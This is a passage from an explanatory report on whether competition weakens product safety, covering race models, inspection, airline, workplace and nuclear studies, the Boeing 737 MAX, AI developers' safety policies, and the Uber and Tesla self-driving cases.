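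Liability can reverse the result, making it more profitable to keep the safeguard whatever the rival does. If dropping the safeguard costs a firm 5 in expected damages, a firm whose rival keeps its safeguard earns 9 by dropping its own, instead of 14, and 10 by keeping it. If the rival drops its safeguard, the firm earns 3 by dropping its own and 5 by keeping it.

Any cost above 4 would deter both firms from dropping the safeguard. If the cost is between 3 and 4, dropping the safeguard pays only when the rival keeps its own, so the market can settle with one careful firm and one careless one. Damages deter a firm if they exceed what it gains by cutting safety, even if they don't equal the harm. Liability that works in one market can therefore fail in a more competitive one, where a firm gains more by cutting safety. If a firm could earn 20 by dropping the safeguard alone, it would still have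 15 after paying its damages.

### When firms can cooperate

Askell and colleagues at OpenAI used the same kind of table to ask when AI developers would cooperate on safety. The answer depends on the four payoffs and on trust, meaning the probability *p* that a firm assigns to its rival keeping the safeguard. Cooperation becomes more likely if the payoff rises for mutual caution (10 in the table) or for a careful firm with a careless rival (5), or if it falls for a careless firm with a careful rival (14) or for mutual carelessness (8).

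A firm keeps the safeguard if 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*) is greater than 14*p* + 8(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that its rival keeps it too. With these payoffs it never is, so trusting the rival doesn't change the firm's choice. But suppose customers notice when one firm's robots are more dangerous and buy fewer of them, which cuts the profit for a firm that weakens its safeguard when its rival does not from 14 to 9. A firm then does better to keep the safeguard if it thinks its rival is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same. Trust can now change its decision, and so can anything that makes a rival's promise believable, such as letting outsiders inspect the product.

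Firms also have more reason to keep their safeguards if they expect to go on competing with each other. In the original table, a firm that drops its safeguard earns 4 more in the first year. If its rival responds by dropping its own for good, the firm earns 8 instead of 10 in every later year. Dropping the safeguard therefore becomes unprofitable once the firms expect to compete for more than two further years, provided that each can see what the other has done.

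Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. They offer no data for this, but the explanation fits the table, where a penalty of 5 was enough to change both firms' choices.

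### A model of a technology race

In the two-firm game a safeguard is either present or absent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each competitor choose how much safety to give up. They had in mind teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, though they say that the model also applies to other races with a large advantage for the winner. A journal published it in 2016. It works as follows:

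1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ*. If *µ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.
3. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
4. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

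Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it also adds a chance *ε* of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ*/(*en*) is more than 1, they choose complete safety.

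When *e* and *µ* both equal 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. If two teams each valued the other's success half as much as their own, the risk would fall to zero.

More information about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. Two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2 choose complete safety if they know nothing about capabilities. The risk of disaster rises to 33 per cent if each team knows its own capability, and to 42 per cent if each also knows its rival's. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead.

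Adding competitors can raise or lower the danger. Suppose each team knows only its own capability, and enmity is 0.5. When *µ* is 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent. When *µ* is 5, the same change lowers it from 3 to about 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four opponents than one.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The race happens once and has a single winner, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the disaster is equally bad for every team. No customer, insurer or court penalizes a team for taking risks.

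### How people behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether people behave as such models predict. They paired participants recruited online, and each played a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose either Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

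The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the points. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

In a race of average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average about 61 points in the low-risk group, 27 in the middle group and 7 in the high-risk group. Players in the two riskier groups were therefore much better off if both chose Safe. But a player could win by choosing Unsafe in just one more round than the rival, so each had a reason to choose it slightly more often than the other.

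The 338 participants in the main analysis chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 per cent. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction.

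In analyses that the researchers chose afterwards, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, depending on the statistical model. This fits the two-firm game, in which a firm that expects its rival to cut safety has no reason to hold back. But in the regression that the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others overall, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and chance could plausibly explain that increase (*p* = 0.057).

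The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. The effect was barely significant in the fullest model (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in a similar one. After a player's own Unsafe move, being behind was estimated to lower the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

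The experiment had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show how much competition reduced players' caution. Players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a firm that weakens a robot's protective rule mostly puts other people at risk.

### Separating the reasons to race

A race can tempt a firm to hurry for several reasons, which Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure separately. The economist Li Gan models three companies that are developing advanced AI, any of which could cause a catastrophe that ruins all three. Gan asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the accumulated danger before a company accepted it. In the main example this hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month, which has three parts:

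- **Discounting (0.25):** later profits are worth less than earlier ones. This would be the whole hurdle if all three companies followed a common rule.
- **Shared hazard (0.50):** each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.
- **The contest (7.5):** a company that arrives earlier is more likely to take the commercial prize from its rivals.

The last figure comes largely from the assumptions. Gan assumed that racing companies devote half of their computing power to making models more capable, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The example also assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25 per cent, the whole hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent a month, and the part due to the contest falls to about 1 per cent.

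The contest's share of the extra risk also depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first eliminates 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it after the shared-hazard problem has been removed eliminates only 39 per cent. The effects of the two causes multiply, so no single percentage describes how much the contest contributes.

Gan's comparison between one careful company and a common rule is easier to apply to robot makers. If all three companies slow to the pace that is best for them as a group, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 per cent. If only one slows to that pace, the risk falls to 57 per cent, because the other two slow down much less. Similarly, a robot maker that keeps a safeguard while its rivals drop theirs would protect only the people near its own machines.

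### Do the models fit robots?

Robot accidents differ from the disasters in the race models. A robot that fails usually hurts one person or a few, in one place, and the people there can see what happened. The maker's competitors survive and may gain customers. In the Armstrong model with two teams, and with *e* and *µ* equal to 1, suppose the loser collects half the value of the prize whenever the winner's project fails. Winning is then worth *s* − (1 − *s*)/2 more than losing, instead of *s* more. Setting this difference equal to 1/2 gives a safety level of two-thirds, so the risk of disaster falls from 50 to 33 per cent.

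With robots, the shared hazard in Gan's model nearly disappears, because one maker's accident does not destroy the other makers. But Gan leaves out harm to people outside the industry, which is the main externality with robots.

The advantage of being first to market is also doubtful. Several makers can sell robots side by side, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers, because they can learn from the pioneers' research and face less uncertainty about the market and its regulation. The two-firm game still applies without a first-mover advantage, because it requires only that customers prefer a faster or cheaper robot.

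Customers may also pay for safety, and economists have long argued that this gives firms a reason to provide it. Suppose the buyer of the robot in the first example is a warehouse that would bear 40 per cent of the cost of an injury to its staff. The $400 safeguard saves the warehouse $320, so it should be willing to pay up to $320 more for a robot that has one. The maker also saves $240 in damages, so it gains up to $560 by fitting the safeguard. But the warehouse has to believe that the safeguard works. If it discounts the maker's claims by half, it will pay only $160 more, and the maker will just break even.

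A good reputation could supply that belief, but a maker builds one slowly if buyers judge it by accidents. If a maker sells 1,000 of these robots without the safeguard, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of them ever causes the $5 million injury. With the safeguard, the chance is 96 per cent. Buyers who waited for accidents would usually be unable to tell the two makers apart. Reputation should work better for large fleets and for common minor injuries, because enough injuries occur to show a difference.

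A serious accident can cost a firm far more than the damages. The maker in the first example expects to pay $1.5 million for each injury. If each injury would also cost it more than $1 million in future profits, the safeguard is worth its $400. An established manufacturer could easily lose that much, so it may have a strong commercial reason to be careful even where the law is weak.

A struggling start-up may gain by skipping safety tests. Suppose six more weeks of testing would cut its chance of a ruinous accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent but raise its chance of running out of money by 5 percentage points. Either event would end the company, so its owners are better off skipping the tests. The threat of bankruptcy deters a firm only if it would otherwise expect to survive. Shavell's limit still applies, because the owners cannot lose more than the whole company, however badly someone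 is hurt.

Insurance should suit robots better than it suits the catastrophes in the race models. An insurer with many customers can absorb a $5 million claim, and unrelated accidents in different factories are fairly easy to price. This advantage disappears if a maker sends the same faulty software to thousands of robots at once, because the claims could then arrive together.

Courts, customers, insurers and rivals can respond only to what they can find out. A firm under pressure to save money therefore has more reason to make changes that are hard to notice, such as raising a stopping threshold in a software update or ending weekly tests, than to remove a scanner.

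## Does competition make firms less safe in practice?

Researchers have tested the effect of competition on safety mainly in industries with longer public records than robotics, such as vehicle inspection, aviation, manufacturing and nuclear power. Their findings conflict, perhaps because only some industries come close to the assumptions of the two-firm game. In that game, both firms drop a safeguard because customers prefer the faster or cheaper product and accidents cost the firms little.

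### Inspectors who compete for customers

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of the test, so garages can't attract customers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied a period when the test earned a garage only $11 or $27, while servicing and repairs on one popular model cost its owner about $2,200 a year. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

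The researchers analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 and counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles. On average, 93 per cent of cars passed, and each additional rival raised that figure by 0.07 percentage points. This small effect is equivalent to passing one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. It rose to 0.09 points when the researchers allowed for mileage, age, model and neighbourhood.

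Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating, because pass rates could also be higher near rival garages if garages cluster where cars are cleaner. Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles and have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when other garages were nearby. The researchers also compared older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but the car must then be driven many miles before its computer has repeated all its self-checks. Cars built before 2001 could pass with two checks unfinished and newer cars with only one, so erasing the codes worked better on older cars. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones.

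Garages in their first year of testing responded about four times as strongly to each rival as established garages did. Forty per cent of new garages closed within a year, which meant that many of them had little future business to protect. The start-up that gains by skipping safety tests is in a similar position.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect of competition in Chile, using more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles. The government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area, and about half of the areas had only one. When a new competitor arrived, the chance that a car passed its full inspection at an existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part rose from 90 to about 95 per cent, so firms rejected about half as many polluting cars. The increase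 began at least six months before the competitor opened, perhaps because firms wanted a reputation for easy passes by the time customers had a choice.

Most of this change came with the first competitor, and further entrants added little. This would explain the small effect in New York, where many garages already had rivals and may already have been lenient. Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several competing firms, and found almost no effect there either. Comparing five competitors with six can therefore miss most of the harm from competition.

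Air pollution rose by about 20 per cent in areas that gained a competitor. That figure is less certain than the change in pass rates, because the government added firms mainly where the number of vehicles was growing, and extra traffic also pollutes. The researchers found no increase in road accidents, even though firms also passed more cars on the safety part of the inspection. They suggest that drivers notice bad brakes and repair them or drive more carefully, but have little reason to fix an exhaust that harms other people.

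### Firms that are short of money

Competition can also affect safety indirectly, by reducing the profits that pay for it. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident records of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins in the previous year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, this meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

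That estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, which makes it unlikely that the link exists only because well-managed airlines are both more profitable and safer. The link seemed strongest at smaller airlines and was absent at the largest, although the accident data were too sparse to confirm the difference. Data on less serious incidents showed the difference more clearly, but airlines may vary in how fully they report those incidents.

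A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, described by BYU, found that accidents were most likely when an airline's results were close to its profit target. The chance of an accident fell by 7 per cent for every 10 per cent that results were above or below the target. Managers who can only just reach a target may be more tempted to cut spending on safety than managers who have already missed it badly.

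Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found a similar link between company finances and injuries across many US industries. They matched injury records from individual workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6 per cent of the average rate.

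Debt might be a sign of other problems, so the researchers also examined three outside events that changed companies' cash flow: a 2004 tax break on foreign profits, the 2008 financial crisis and large swings in the oil price. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would lower injuries by 8 to 12 per cent. The crisis is the weakest test because injury trends at the affected and unaffected workplaces already differed before it began.

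Cohn and Wardlaw also estimate, very roughly, that each injury costs the company about $99,000, so some of these firms were probably skipping precautions that would have paid for themselves. A company that cannot pay this month's bills may still skip such precautions. A shortage of cash is a different problem from an externality, and making the firm pay more damages later would do less to solve it.

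Higher prices can make a workplace less safe, however. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries and breaches of safety rules in US metal mines increased when metal prices rose. Each hour of production was then worth more, so slowing down for safety cost more. Extra cash reduced injuries when it came without this incentive to keep production going. By the same logic, a false stop that costs a warehouse $30 in an ordinary week might cost $100 during a holiday rush, when the warehouse would have the strongest reason to loosen the safety setting.

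None of these studies measures competition itself. A rival can squeeze a firm's profits, but so can a recession or a bad investment.

### Imports and injuries at work

The growth of Chinese exports gave economists a more direct test, because it exposed some American factories to much more competition than others. McManus and Schaur examined injuries at US manufacturers between 1996 and 2007 in *The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health* (2014), a working paper that was published in a journal in 2016. They estimate that the additional imports raised injuries by 0.51 cases a year per 100 workers on average and by 1.02 at the smallest plants, with no clear increase at the largest. They attribute 62,000 to 90,000 injuries and illnesses a year between 2001 and 2007 to import competition, or about 7 per cent of all cases in manufacturing.

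Their explanation resembles Shavell's judgment-proof firm. A firm bears many of the costs of an injury, such as higher insurance premiums and a worse reputation, only later and only if it still exists. A plant that expects to close therefore has less reason to avoid these costs, and it can survive a little longer by pushing its workers harder.

A second study, by Mao, used injury records from 2002 to 2011 and also found that Chinese competition raised injury rates. According to a summary from Temple University (2025), the competition reduced firms' revenue and their spending on safety. Heavy drinking also increased, especially among men, so some of the extra injuries may have come from workers' stress. The harm was smaller at firms whose products differed more from their competitors', as one would expect if those firms had less need to cut costs.

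Studies of safety violations have found opposite effects. Islam, Loriot and Rahman (2025), in *The impact of product market competition on workplace safety*, found more violations and higher penalties at firms facing intense competition, and used cuts in import tariffs to test whether competition was the cause. Labour unions weakened the effect. But Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Do Product Market Threats Discipline Corporate Misconduct?*, found that firms under greater competitive threat committed fewer violations of various kinds and had better worker-safety practices. They argue that customers and others who can easily go elsewhere punish misconduct more severely.

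Both could be right about different kinds of competition. A tariff cut mostly brings in cheaper goods, which rewards firms for cutting costs, whereas a firm whose customers care about its conduct may lose them by breaking the law. Violation counts are also an imperfect measure of danger, because they include only the violations that inspectors find. As Cohn and Wardlaw point out, a firm can also cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking any rule. The injury studies are therefore better evidence about safety, and they mostly suggest that competition reduces it, at least in small firms that compete on cost.

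### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor led an automatic flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. The official investigations give an unusually detailed account of how commercial pressure can affect the design of a safety-critical system.

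Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after Airbus began selling a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing put larger engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, and it added the flight-control software MCAS because the engines changed how the plane handled. In *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that competition with Airbus led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule.

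Airlines wanted a plane that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. Southwest's first order was for 150 planes, so the discount could have cost Boeing $150 million on that order alone. The House report describes a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training. They proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

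MCAS originally acted only when the plane was both at a steep angle to the airflow and under high g-force. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and removed the g-force condition, which would not be met at those speeds. Boeing also let MCAS move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The aircraft had two angle sensors, but a wrong reading from one could now activate a much stronger function. A Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The safety assessment assumed that pilots would react within 4 seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic.

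In its 2019 final report on the first crash, Indonesia's transport safety committee listed reliance on one sensor among nine contributing factors. The others included a badly calibrated replacement sensor, poor maintenance records and the lack of guidance on MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

The evidence that competition was a cause is strongest for training. Boeing had a contract that penalised it if regulators demanded more training, and its employees discussed how to avoid that outcome. The evidence is weaker for the single sensor. Nobody has produced a document showing that Boeing rejected a second sensor because of Airbus, and engineers who underestimated the hazard could have made the same choice without a rival. A monopoly manufacturer would also have wanted to save its customers the cost of simulators, because they would then pay more for the plane. Airbus faced the same competition,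 but its A320 sat higher off the ground, so larger engines were easier to fit.

Investigators also disagree about how far the problem spread within Boeing. The House report blames production pressure and a culture of concealment. In a 2021 settlement, the US Department of Justice said that two technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS, but that the misconduct was not pervasive and senior management had not facilitated it. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in that settlement, over sixteen times the discount on Southwest's first order, so if it weakened safety to save money, it badly underestimated the cost.

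### Industries that stayed safe

From the late 1990s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with those that stayed under price regulation and found that safety had, if anything, improved after the sales, although critics had feared that the new owners would neglect it. Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all decreased, while the reactors produced more electricity.

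Hausman suggests that the market gave owners a reason to be careful. A nuclear plant is cheap to run once built, so every day of a safety shutdown cost the new owners large profits. Regulated utilities could often pass their costs on to customers, so they had less to lose. The argument depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and it may fail for a plant that is about to shut permanently. Hausman's data also cannot directly measure the risk of a major disaster, which people fear most from a reactor.

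Lei and Tsai re-examined the evidence on unplanned shutdowns in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. After correcting what they saw as problems with the data and method, they found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. They disagree about whether competition made reactors safer, but neither side found that it made them more dangerous.

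Rose similarly found no increase in accident risk among US airlines after 1978, when the government stopped controlling their fares and routes. The Cato Institute, which favours deregulation, quotes her later finding that accident rates up to 1986 stayed close to the earlier downward trend or slightly below it. A review of deregulation in US aviation, US railways and British nuclear power also found no evidence of widespread safety lapses, according to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*.

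These results are compatible with the link between profits and accidents. In one of Rose's models, accident rates fell by about 7 per cent a year for reasons common to all airlines, such as better aircraft. A one-standard-deviation drop in profit raised an airline's rate by about 8 per cent, which offset roughly one year of that improvement. An effect of that size could easily go unnoticed in industry totals, although passengers on the financially weaker airlines would still face the higher risk.

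Car makers provide the clearest case of competition improving safety. The US government began publishing crash-test results in 1979, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and Euro NCAP followed with influential programmes in the 1990s. In 1997, car makers complained that no car could earn four stars under Euro NCAP's criteria, but a Volvo earned them within months.

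Good ratings also correspond to fewer deaths. In a study of real crashes, Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund of IIHS (2011) found that drivers of cars rated good in its side-impact test were 70 per cent less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side than drivers of cars rated poor. They allowed for the driver's age and sex and for the vehicle's type and weight. Careful people may still choose better-rated cars, and regulators were tightening requirements over the same period, so the ratings probably aren't the only reason cars became safer.

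Car makers competed on what safety tests measured. In 2012, IIHS introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and many makers strengthened their cars to pass it. In 2016, IIHS ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all earned a good rating on the driver's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating. Makers also put the people inside the car, including the buyer, ahead of pedestrians. Euro NCAP scored pedestrian protection separately until 2009, and for years makers did much worse on it than on occupant protection.

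### What buyers can see, and who gets hurt

Two differences explain much of this pattern: whether buyers can judge safety before they pay, and whether they are the people at risk.

| Case | Can the buyer judge safety? | Who is at risk? | Result under competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Yes, but the buyer wants a pass | Everyone who breathes the air | More lenient tests |
| Factory work | Buyers of the goods rarely can | Workers | Mostly more injuries, especially at small plants |
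| 737 MAX | Airlines did not know about MCAS | Passengers and crew | Two crashes, with competition a disputed cause |
| Protection of car occupants | Yes, from published ratings | The buyer and passengers | Large improvements |
| Protection of pedestrians | Yes, from published ratings | Other people | Slower improvements |

Information alone is not enough to make firms safer. Drivers in New York could tell which garages were lenient and used that knowledge to find an easy pass. Ratings help most when buyers want the protection the ratings describe.

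Households cannot judge the safety of the nuclear reactor that supplies their electricity, and its neighbours bear the risk whether or not they buy from it. Plant owners still had a reason to be careful, because a fault could stop their income at once. A regulator that can close a plant can therefore give its owners the incentive to be careful that well-informed buyers would otherwise provide.

Different robots belong in different places on this table. A household buying a humanoid would want it to be safe but could not easily test it, so published ratings might help a great deal. A warehouse operator can demand test results from the maker, but its workers bear most of the physical risk, and its interest in their safety depends partly on what injuries cost it. A delivery robot on a pavement is closer to the emissions test, because the customer wants a quick delivery and the pedestrian has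 no part in the sale.

### AI developers' conditional promises

Customers of AI companies also find it hard to judge the most serious risks, many of which would fall on other people. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity rating among 24 AI risks, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if current practices continued. Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as expert belief rather than real-world frequencies.

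Developers' own policies are better evidence that competition affects their decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

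Anthropic went further in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026. It dropped an earlier commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, and separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. A firm in the two-firm game that expects its rival to drop the safeguard reasons the same way. The argument may be correct, but any developer can use it, and if all of them do, none will pause.

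Competition does not always override safety concerns. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI accepted a delay while its rivals kept selling their models. But it set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, so customers had to trust that it would do the same next time.

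## Have self-driving car companies traded caution for speed or convenience?

Self-driving car accidents are better documented in public than those of any other robot. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, and investigators have reconstructed several crashes in detail. The records for Uber, Tesla, Cruise and Waymo show fairly clearly what the cars did, but less clearly why the companies designed them that way.

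### Uber and the one-second delay

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

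| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The classification returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
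| 1.2 | 43.2 | The software predicts a collision that steering can no longer avoid, and a one-second braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The car detected Herzberg early enough to stop, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it treated her as a new object with no known direction of travel. The designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered them.

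Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms would otherwise have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but nothing alerted the operator when the delay began. Afterward, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it slowed gently, even though hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

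Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s². A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, assuming brakes that respond instantly, suggests that the car would have hit Herzberg at 31 to 35 mph instead of 39 if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, with no delay but with the same limits. With the faster build-up Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 22 mph. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated in 2011 that a pedestrian's average risk of death is 10 per cent at 23 mph, 25 per cent at 32 and 50 per cent at 42.

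The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented Herzberg's death, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of how she crossed the road. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Both companies said the braking was switched off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Uber had solved both problems by the time it resumed testing nine months after the crash.

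About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two operators to one. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had simplified the second operator's note-taking, and that the change let it run more test cars. According to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, the company could log twice as many miles with the same two people, and a safety driver emailed concerns to the head of the self-driving unit.

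The remaining operator was streaming a television programme on her phone on the night of the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. But it also noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, especially when failures are rare. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. The NTSB blamed these weaknesses on an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

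Journalists have alleged that Uber weakened the braking for commercial reasons, but the NTSB did not make that finding. In *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, Matousek and Bort cite employees and internal documents as evidence that the unit turned off emergency braking partly to impress Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a planned demonstration ride. An article republished by HITB adds that a November 2017 document encouraged engineers to limit "bad experiences" to one per ride. Two days later, an email announced that the car would no longer make emergency decisions such as braking hard on its own.

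The timing is suggestive, but a wish for fewer false alarms would also explain the change. Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* printed the executives' answers to their staff. Eric Meyhofer, who ran the unit, called the reporting sensational. Khosrowshahi denied that it accurately reflected the unit but admitted that the company had "screwed up".

False stops can also be dangerous. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. A car that brakes when the driver behind doesn't expect it is likely to be hit this way. Days before the death, Uber manager Robbie Miller reportedly warned executives that the cars were "routinely in accidents" (Sherman, 2018, *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*).

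After the crash, Uber removed the delay, restored the second operator and let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision. It reported no increase in false alarms, though it was now testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45. The delay therefore seems to have been unnecessary at low speeds. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, in 2020 and now offers rides in other companies' driverless cars.

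### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), steer and brake, but a human driver has to supervise them in customers' cars. In October 2020 Tesla sent a small group of FSD users software that let their cars roll through a junction with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 mph. The Drive links the behaviour to two driving profiles owners could select, "Average" and "Assertive".

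According to Tesla's recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the function worked only when the car had good visibility and detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, and when every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. By January 2022 the function was on 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that the function had caused, but after two meetings with NHTSA the company agreed to disable it with a software update. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said "there were no safety issues".

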